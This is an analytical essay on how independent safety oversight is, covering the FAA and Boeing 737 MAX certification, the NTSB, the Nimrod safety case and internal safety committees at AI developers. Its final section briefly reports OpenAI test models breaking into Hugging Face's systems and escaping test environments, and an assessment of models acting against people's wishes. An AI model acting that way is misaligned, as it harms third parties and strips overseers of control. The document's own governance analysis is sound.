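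The president's influence over the agency has also grown. Commissioners have fixed five-year terms, meant to keep them at some distance from the White House. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that the Court gave the president this power in June 2026 and that critics warned he could use it against the NRC. The 1974 act separated the regulators from the promoters, but the president still appoints the leaders of both. The defense board depends on the White House in the same way.

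Congress has not recombined the agencies, and many of the new rules are still proposals. Accident statistics will not soon show whether the changes are dangerous because serious accidents, as with naval reactors, are so rare that even a doubled rate could go unnoticed for decades.

Meanwhile, the NRC is relying more on the promoters' information. In October 2026 it finalized a rule that lets applicants for commercial licenses use analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Energy Department and the military. This may avoid much duplicated testing, and the data may well be sound. But the Energy Department inherited the AEC's job of developing reactors, so the NRC will need to repeat some of the tests or analyses itself to catch the department's mistakes.

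## Aircraft certification, the Boeing 737 MAX and accident investigators

Manufacturers cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. Like the NRC, the FAA can refuse approval, and in 1996 Congress ended its dual mandate to promote and regulate aviation. But the agency has too few engineers to check every part of a modern aircraft, so it authorizes manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking.

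The best-known failure of this system is the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it partisan, but its account of the software relies largely on Boeing's own emails and documents. It also draws on the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019),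 written by a panel the FAA set up after the crashes. The panel's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Europe and Indonesia (Bellamy, 2019).

### How the FAA delegates its checking

A manufacturer must show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Under delegation, an employee of the manufacturer can make that finding for the FAA. For example, one Boeing engineer might design a valve, and another might review the test results and accept them on the government's behalf. The FAA has worked this way for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do something similar.

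Until 2005, the FAA individually appointed the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the newer program, the FAA authorizes the company, which selects and manages these representatives itself. Boeing had about 1,500 of them when the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the system. The company pays and supervises them, and its managers filter what the representatives pass on to the FAA. The filtering spared the FAA's experts many questions, but the review found that it also kept concerns from reaching them freely.

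The FAA had 45 people overseeing Boeing, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each of the company's aircraft programs. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

The FAA was supposed to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but the FAA has to recognize what is new or critical, and the company knows the design first. If the company describes a new feature as a small change to an old one, the FAA may never examine the feature closely.

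### The pilot as the backup

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled near a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

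The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. They stick out from the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them, and a damaged one could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing had put an earlier version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

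Whether the MAX's version needed a second sensor depended on how dangerous a false activation would be. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, the figure also used in FAA guidance, and did not rate the danger high enough to require a second sensor, which in effect left the pilots as the backup.

Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would react quickly enough. In a simulator session in November 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic." From 2015, Boeing recorded in an engineering document that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, but that if they took more than ten, they could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Four of Boeing's FAA representatives knew about the test. The House committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

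One pilot's slow reaction does not show how often real crews would react slowly, but even occasional slow reactions would matter. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a sensor failed badly once in 100,000 hours and one crew in 100 reacted too slowly, MCAS would destroy an aircraft about once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the guidance allows.

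Multiplying the two rates also assumes that crews react as quickly during a sensor failure as at other times, which is unlikely. On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, the same faulty sensor produced false speed and altitude readings and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The sensor was therefore a common cause, because it made MCAS misfire and distracted the pilots who were supposed to correct it. US accident investigators later pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had not included these other alarms.

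### The redesign in 2016

At first MCAS could operate only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On March 30, 2016, two senior managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

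A few hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot did. Boeing was now relying on airline pilots to counteract the more powerful MCAS if it malfunctioned, though most of them did not know the system existed.

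Some people at Boeing asked the right questions. In December 2015 one of the FAA representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS kept working against the pilot on a test flight, an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. An engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. Another did not think so, but added that pilots who fought MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim," with the stabilizer far out of position, as happened on both of the flights that crashed.

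The committee found that the representatives' concerns had stayed inside Boeing. In 2017 another representative learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. That person did not tell the FAA either.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS. In its reply to the committee, the company said it had repeatedly mentioned the system to regulators, described it as new and told them it now worked at low speeds. It also said FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests.

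The committee mainly objected to how Boeing presented MCAS. In 2013, employees worried that if they emphasized it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and a representative of the FAA at Boeing agreed. The company wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training.

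The international panel, which the House committee quotes at length, found that Boeing had not updated some of its certification documents to describe the expanded version of MCAS. Disconnected groups at the FAA had received information about the system in fragments. The agency had 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, but none on MCAS. The panel thought that specialists who fully understood the system would probably have asked for one, and that such a paper would have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

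The FAA also gave up its best chance to examine MCAS closely. In April 2015 it decided to retain approval of the stabilizer's safety analysis. Boeing submitted that analysis in November 2016, and a month later the FAA accepted it and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second analysis, which covered MCAS, because some information needed correcting, but it let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA first examined MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Its draft review found that Boeing had complied with the rules.

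Questioning Boeing's leaders might not have helped. Michael Teal, the program's chief engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used only one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The first three safety issues in the FAA's later summary of its MAX review (2022) were the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

### Pressure on the representatives

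In November 2016, as the MAX neared certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who represented the FAA, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of those who had perceived pressure had encountered it more than once. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of having two roles. Boeing's chief executive later emphasized that 97% understood how to report pressure.

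About a third of the representatives answered the survey, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer. Even if nobody who didn't answer had felt pressure, about one in seven of all the representatives had. The survey does not show how often the pressure changed a decision.

In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of the respondents who worked on aircraft certification thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the staff responded. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to showing up at "a knife fight with Nerf weapons." The committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing, so some of the FAA's weakness was probably regulatory capture.

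### Judging people more than machines

Years before the MAX flew, the sociologist John Downer argued in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) that regulators of complex technology, such as the FAA, cannot do all the checking themselves, because judging a design takes tacit knowledge, which people gain by working on something and cannot fully write down. The manufacturer's engineers have more of this knowledge, so the regulator must leave many technical questions to them and decide whom to trust. A later version of the paper, *Trust and technology*, describes this as regulating at a distance.

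If Downer is right, the change in 2005 was especially risky. An agency that relies on judging people needs to know them well, yet the FAA let Boeing choose the representatives and act as the intermediary between them and the agency. One engineer who had worked under both systems recalled that representatives in the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought the new system lacked that check.

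But tacit knowledge explains only part of what went wrong with MCAS. Boeing had written down the number of sensors, the stabilizer's range of movement and the pilot's slow reaction, and an FAA engineer could have understood any of these facts in a minute. The FAA mainly needed fuller disclosure and more staff to read it. But somebody still had to pick out the few important facts from a mass of paperwork, and the representatives who asked about the sensor could do that because they worked with the system.

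### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review what a critical design feature assumes about pilots' behavior before it delegates findings about that feature. With MCAS, this would have required someone at the agency to examine the four-second assumption, but the reviewer might have accepted it because FAA guidance contained the same figure.

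Other parts of the law fit Downer's view that regulators have to judge people. The FAA approves the company's choice of representatives, who can speak to the agency directly, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Congress kept delegation. AVweb noted that the international panel had also called for improving the certification system rather than replacing it.

Boeing still pays the representatives. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the representatives' management, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and decisions about whom to lay off first.

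In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery. This did not prevent the next serious failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Cabin trim covers those bolts in a finished aircraft, so an inspector at the end of the production line is unlikely to notice that they are missing.

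In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years. That September it let the company issue some airworthiness certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The alternation could be a useful test of delegation. The aircraft should be much the same from week to week, so Boeing's representatives would probably be missing defects if they regularly found fewer than the FAA's inspectors did.

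### Investigators who do not regulate

A regulator that investigates a crash may have to judge its own approval of the aircraft. In the United States, crashes are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not certify aircraft or write safety rules. The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it a separate agency in 1974, reasoning that investigators could not do their work properly while attached to any other part of the government.

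The board has used this freedom to criticize the FAA. After a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, it found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA's review had not caught this. In 2025 it blamed the Alaska Airlines accident on Boeing's poor training and oversight of its factory workers, and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed. But the board is not independent of the president, who nominates its five members and removed its vice chairman in May 2025.

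The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses. It also has the wreckage and the flight recorders, so it depends less than a certifier does on records that the manufacturer chose to create. For example, Boeing could not find any paperwork on the removal of the Alaska Airlines panel, but investigators could tell from the panel itself that the bolts had been missing. Because the board has both independence and access, proposals for an AI accident investigator often use it as a model.

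Like the defense board, the NTSB can only recommend changes, although the Secretary of Transportation must reply. The NTSB published its findings on the 787 battery in November 2014. Two years later, the FAA let Boeing approve a safety analysis of the MAX's stabilizer that left out similarly serious effects.

Investigators also start work only after an accident, and they may not finish before the next one. Indonesia was still investigating the Lion Air crash, with help from the NTSB, when a second MAX crashed less than five months after the first. Insurance Journal reported that in September 2019, six months after the second crash, the NTSB called for better flight testing of systems like MCAS.

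### Manufacturers as parties to the investigation

The NTSB has only a few hundred employees, so it too relies on manufacturers for technical knowledge. It invites organizations to join an investigation as parties if they were involved in the accident and can supply technical experts. These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by law. Their specialists work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, on subjects such as engines or aircraft structures.

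Parties to an NTSB investigation help gather the facts and can submit proposed conclusions, but they cannot release information about the investigation without permission or send lawyers or insurers to take part. The NTSB's staff write the analysis without the parties, and the board members vote on the probable cause. By contrast, an FAA representative at Boeing can make the official finding.

The parties to an accident investigation also have reason to watch one another. A manufacturer may prefer to blame the pilots, and the pilots' union will look hard for a flaw in the design. A certification review has no such opponent. This rivalry helps much less if all the parties share an assumption about, for example, how fast a pilot will react.

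Even so, a manufacturer that expects lawsuits has a strong interest in how investigators describe the facts. It also sees evidence early, while the victims' families and their lawyers cannot take part in the investigation. Researchers at RAND, who reviewed the system for the NTSB around 2000, warned about this conflict of interest and urged the board to make more use of outside experts.

The NTSB enforced its rules against Boeing in June 2024, after the company gave reporters unpublished details of the Alaska Airlines investigation. The board cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering and barred the company from questioning witnesses at a public hearing. But it let Boeing remain a party to the investigation, presumably because it still needed the company's engineers.

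## The Nimrod crash and Britain's Military Aviation Authority

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. By 2005, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, a written argument that the aircraft was acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis, and a project team at the ministry managed the work. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. Unlike the FAA's representatives at Boeing, QinetiQ's staff did not work for the manufacturer, but they approved BAE's work without reading its reports.

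The main account of these events is *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who investigated for the defense secretary. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary. Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, worked in ministry premises and borrowed some ministry staff. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington nevertheless thought the review's conclusions and its naming of the people at fault left no doubt about its independence.

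### How a safety case is supposed to work

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument might be, for example, that fuel cannot ignite in one part of an aircraft because nothing there gets hot enough. The evidence would include drawings, temperature measurements and inspections of the actual aircraft. If any of that evidence is wrong, the argument may fail.

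Until 1974, British safety law consisted mostly of detailed rules for particular industries. Regulators added more rules after accidents, but the rules could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act set general goals instead, and safety cases became a common way for companies to show that they had met them. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required safety cases for offshore installations. Regulations extended the requirement to military aircraft in September 2002.

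The method makes the people who know a system best responsible for finding its dangers. But those people usually want to keep using the system, so they may look only for reasons to call it safe. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work the manual summarizes, argued that the method depends on someone skilled enough to challenge the safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases.

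### A fire with no broken part

The danger in the Nimrod built up over 20 years. In about 1969, the original manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air through a bay beside a fuel tank. In about 1979, its successor company added an air-conditioning system that drew hot air through the duct during flight. In about 1989, the successor also fitted permanent equipment for refueling in the air. During refueling, fuel could overflow from a valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep into the bay with the hot duct.

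Haddon-Cave thought this was the most likely cause of the fire. According to the authority's manual, it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. The valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the crew flew the aircraft correctly. Design decisions had created a latent condition that could cause an accident without any active failure. Haddon-Cave (2017) later said the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because they could not reach it and the area had no automatic fire suppression.

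Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it, so they relied on photographs and recording equipment. BAE said the cause would never be conclusively determined. The coroner disagreed with Haddon-Cave about where the fuel came from. Even so, all three of Haddon-Cave's possible fuel sources involved the same hot duct in the same bay, which the safety case should have identified as a serious fire hazard.

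### How three organizations approved the safety case

BAE carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's project team carried out the third. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, which Pennington quotes.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open," meaning it had not finished dealing with them, and 30% "Unclassified," meaning it had not rated their risk. The two groups overlap, and hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE had made only vague recommendations for further work. According to the review, BAE deliberately did not tell the ministry at handover meetings in 2004 how many hazards it had left unresolved.

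The project team could have found this out by reading the reports carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, with too little supervision, and it accepted BAE's work. The team then rated the remaining hazards itself and called H73 "Tolerable."

QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed person to a critical handover meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

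A commercial motive may explain some of this. *Challenges for MoD ISAs* (David, 2012) cites passages in the review about tension between QinetiQ and the project team, and about how anxious QinetiQ was to stay on good terms with the team and not lose business. Anyone who pays for an audit can put the same pressure on the auditor.

QinetiQ was also a new company. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* explains that it came out of the ministry's own research agency in 2001. The agency's job had included giving the ministry independent advice. In February 2003, while the safety case was in progress, the ministry completed the sale of a stake in QinetiQ to the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, according to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007). QinetiQ now had investors to satisfy, and the ministry was its customer.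 The sale may not have affected the Nimrod work, but the company would understandably have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the ministry.

A reviewer who signs without reading catches nothing, so the chance that both BAE and QinetiQ would miss a danger was the same as the chance that BAE would miss it. The signature may have made matters worse by giving the project team a reason not to check for itself. The review concluded that the team had "outsourced its thinking." This resembles the shirking that Sagan described among guards.

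### What the people who used the aircraft knew

Several errors in the safety case would have been obvious to people who flew or repaired Nimrods. BAE and the project team relied on fire detection and suppression in the bay, which had neither. They assumed that the hot duct operated only while the engines were starting, although crews routinely used it throughout a flight. They also estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988, and by 2006 its operational aircraft were having one every two weeks.

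Crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, did not know that the original safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it. An outside adviser with no special knowledge of the aircraft could have found some of these errors by showing the document to a mechanic.

### The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

According to Haddon-Cave, people at all three organizations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were documenting what they already knew, so careful checking must have seemed pointless. Earlier shuttle flights had similarly reassured NASA's managers.

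The record was less reassuring than they thought. The RAF had already lost at least three Nimrods, including one that was ditched after a fire the crew could not put out. The aircraft had carried permanent refueling equipment only since about 1989, so most earlier flights gave no evidence about the hazard that probably destroyed XV230. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a wake-up call.

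As in the worked example, budget cuts had also weakened both the project team and the ministry's own checks on it. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a target of cutting the logistics organization's costs by 20% in about five years. The team had to deliver savings while supporting an old aircraft in two wars. Over the same period, the ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, stopped full airworthiness audits and removed a level of senior supervision above the team, whose leader later said he had felt "abandoned."

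The RAF's flight safety inspectors had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people and declining experience. Officials dismissed their report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment." The inspectorate later disappeared in the reorganizations.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. He is probably right, since the hazard was already on BAE's list and the ministry could have changed how it used the duct or how it refueled the aircraft. But someone in a department with a savings target would still have had to order either change.

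### A regulator inside the ministry

Haddon-Cave recommended a single independent regulator for military airworthiness, and the Military Aviation Authority opened on April 1, 2010. AIN's *Teething Troubles Beset New UK Military Air Safety Regime* (2014) reports that the authority had 250 staff. Seventy filled new posts, and the others had moved from safety jobs elsewhere in the ministry. The authority's technical director said that industry could not be left with "sole intellectual ownership of airworthiness."

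The authority writes the safety rules for military aviation, which apply to contractors as well as the armed forces. It audits compliance, follows up on its findings, and can require immediate action on a hazard. Engineers responsible for airworthiness can contact it without going through their commanders. The reforms also named "duty holders," officers at several levels who are responsible for the risk to life from the flying they oversee.

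In April 2015, the authority became part of a new Defence Safety Authority, which brought together six military safety regulators. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023), the new authority's director general answers to the defense secretary through a senior civil servant, the second permanent secretary. The director general can also take concerns directly to the defense secretary if the ministry is not dealing with them properly. This reporting line bypasses the officers who run operations and the managers who buy equipment.

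The regulator and the people it checks still answer to the same leaders at the top. The Ministry of Defence's *MAA Charter* called the aviation regulator "independent and autonomous" but kept it inside the ministry. The defense secretary is responsible for both military operations and safety, and can change the newer charter. Britain's civil aviation regulator, the CAA, is a separate legal body outside the government and can prosecute people who break aviation law.

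The authority also relies on the same source of money as those it checks. Haddon-Cave wanted it to have protected funding and staff, but the ministry agreed only in principle and set the authority's budget through the normal planning process. The 2023 charter promises sufficient resources and freedom from "undue financial, political, or operational pressures." But the ministry supplies those resources, so a serious disagreement about what is sufficient would have to go to the defense secretary.

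The Defence Safety Authority also draws its leaders from the armed forces. Its head must be a serving three-star officer, and the current director general and deputy are both from the RAF. The deputy was previously chief air engineer at RAF Brize Norton, according to the authority's *Deputy Director General and Technical Director of the DSA*. Experience like this should help a regulator spot a safety case that does not match the real aircraft, but regulators who have it may also share the assumptions of the people they regulate.

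Britain put military safety regulation and accident investigation in one organization. Its director general oversees the regulators and convenes most inquiries into serious accidents, so an inquiry may have to criticize its own parent organization. The United States avoids this conflict in civil aviation by keeping the NTSB separate from the FAA.

### What later audits found

Haddon-Cave had asked for an independent audit of the new regulator. In 2012, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found that many of his recommendations were complete and that duty holders recognized the regulator's independence and authority. But the regulator had never been fully staffed. The team that ran its incident database had not made full use of the information because of other priorities, and the many new rules had created a backlog of work for duty holders. The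 offices that release aircraft for service use were also still part of the armed forces, where the ministry had left them.

A second panel visited in November 2014. Its members came from Britain's civil aviation and workplace safety regulators, its business department, the US Army and the French military. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)* quotes the authority's former head as saying the panel found that the remaining recommendations had been implemented as intended.

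Carrying out the recommendations did not fix the problem with safety cases. The regulator's own audits found that people in military aviation still had a poor understanding of how to develop a good one. Too often, a safety case was a collection of evidence with no clear argument connecting it. Research commissioned by the regulator led to a report on the problem in October 2016, seven years after Haddon-Cave had made much the same complaint. The regulator deserves credit for finding and publishing this, but the external audits had evidently been a poor guide to whether the documents had improved.

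The ministry also tried to make hired advisers more demanding. In a 2012 presentation prepared with a ministry official, David noted that the ministry expected advisers to ask "Hard Questions" and had ended contracts with some who were not challenging enough. An adviser might now lose work for being too agreeable, although the customer still decides what counts as a useful challenge. QinetiQ also created the post of group safety director in 2010 after commissioning its own review, according to GovCon Wire (2010).

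Shortages of money and people remain a concern. In the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2023 to March 2024* (2024), its director general reported improvement across most of the ministry's organizations but a decline in two, possibly in part because they lacked resources. In DE&S's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026), published for the crash's 20th anniversary, a director of engineering in the ministry's equipment organization acknowledged "significant resource challenges" and said they must not distract staff from safety.

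That organization is also changing how it works. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA/RN/2025/05* (2025) describes a new operating model, on trial for two years from January 2025, and refers to a waiver application made two months earlier. The application gave the regulator a chance to examine at least part of the reorganization before the trial began.

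## Safety teams and committees inside AI companies

Britain kept its military safety regulator inside the ministry it regulates. Companies that train frontier AI models keep many of their checks even closer, among their own researchers, executives and directors. These people can examine a model long before outsiders see it, but most depend on the company for their jobs, and many own shares in it.

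Developers have tried three ways of separating safety work from the rest of the business. They have given a research team its own mandate, asked a named officer or reviewer to challenge risk assessments, and set up a safety body at board level.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a research team called Superalignment. Its job was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

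AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, so the promise resembled a protected budget. But the promised amount was fixed, and would be only 2% of OpenAI's total computing power if that total grew tenfold. No one outside the company could enforce the promise.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up their team, then ten months old. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and had been "sailing against the wind." That is one departing leader's account, but nobody disputes that OpenAI's managers created the team and had the power to dissolve it. The team never had authority over releases, since its job was to develop new safety methods.

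### Officers and reviewers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. The 2024 version made a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive jointly responsible for deciding whether a model's safeguards were good enough to release it. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also a cofounder and the chief science officer. Like the admiral who runs Naval Reactors, Kaplan was responsible for both building the product and keeping it safe, but he did not have the eight-year term that the law gives the admiral.

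Anthropic also asks employees to challenge its written risk assessments. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published a pilot report on whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible." Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, and METR, an outside evaluator, wrote a separate one. Anthropic released both reviews with the report. A published review, like a written dissent at Naval Reactors, is hard for managers to suppress. But the report covered models that Anthropic had already released, so even a damning review would have come too late to prevent their release.

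In its later risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the same risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Such disclosures are more than advertising, but whatever caused the gap, Anthropic's internal checks let it last that long.

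Google DeepMind has relied on councils of its own executives. By 2024 its chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility co-chaired a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed research and products. Shane Legg, a cofounder, led a second council on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Executives this senior can probably delay a release, but the company appoints, pays and can dismiss them. Neither council has publicly stopped a model. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks.

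### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month the company's Superalignment team broke up. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI (2025), a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and advises the company's leaders. The board committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. According to The Decoder, senior management was to brief the committee on safety evaluations, so from the start the committee got much of its information from the people it was checking.

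The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit kept control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's conditions.

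Under the agreement, the committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of stockholders. The chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority but does not need the attorney general's consent.

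The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so the company does not formally choose its own overseers, but the two boards have nearly the same members. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who had criticized the restructuring, found in September 2026 that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The shared directors included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two people who had joined both boards that summer and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

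The states had asked for a little more separation by late October 2026. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. In California's version, the requirement is for one "current" director besides Kolter, which, read literally, means someone who was already a director in October 2025.

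Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano put that risk at about 15% over three years. He did not say in the statement whether he would also join the company's board. The committee now has at least one member who does not assume that AI is "safe anyway," as people assumed about the Nimrod.

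OpenAI must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. NASA's safety offices also depended for money on the programs they checked, but here the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on how much is reasonable. The nonprofit may not have asked for much. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. OpenAI could have assigned people without announcing it, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization."

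The committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the same trial, over a lawsuit by Elon Musk, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence of the committee's power than a charter, because many safety bodies that can stop work never do. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If the company gave way easily because the delays did it little harm, they don't show what would happen if the committee held up a flagship model for six months.

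A power to stop releases also leaves out much of what a developer does. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee had no release to halt. The agreement with California also gives the committee the right to approve company actions on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published the contract that defines this right. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments.

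Unlike the Navy's technical authority, the committee also does not write the rules. OpenAI sets them in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with California and European law. According to the advocates' comparison, it leaves out the advisory group's responsibilities and applies mostly to models released outside the company. The narrower framework is the one California can penalize OpenAI for breaking, so the law probably does little to protect the advisory group's role.

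### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic put its highest-level check partly outside the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so Anthropic's executives cannot simply replace a trustee they find difficult.

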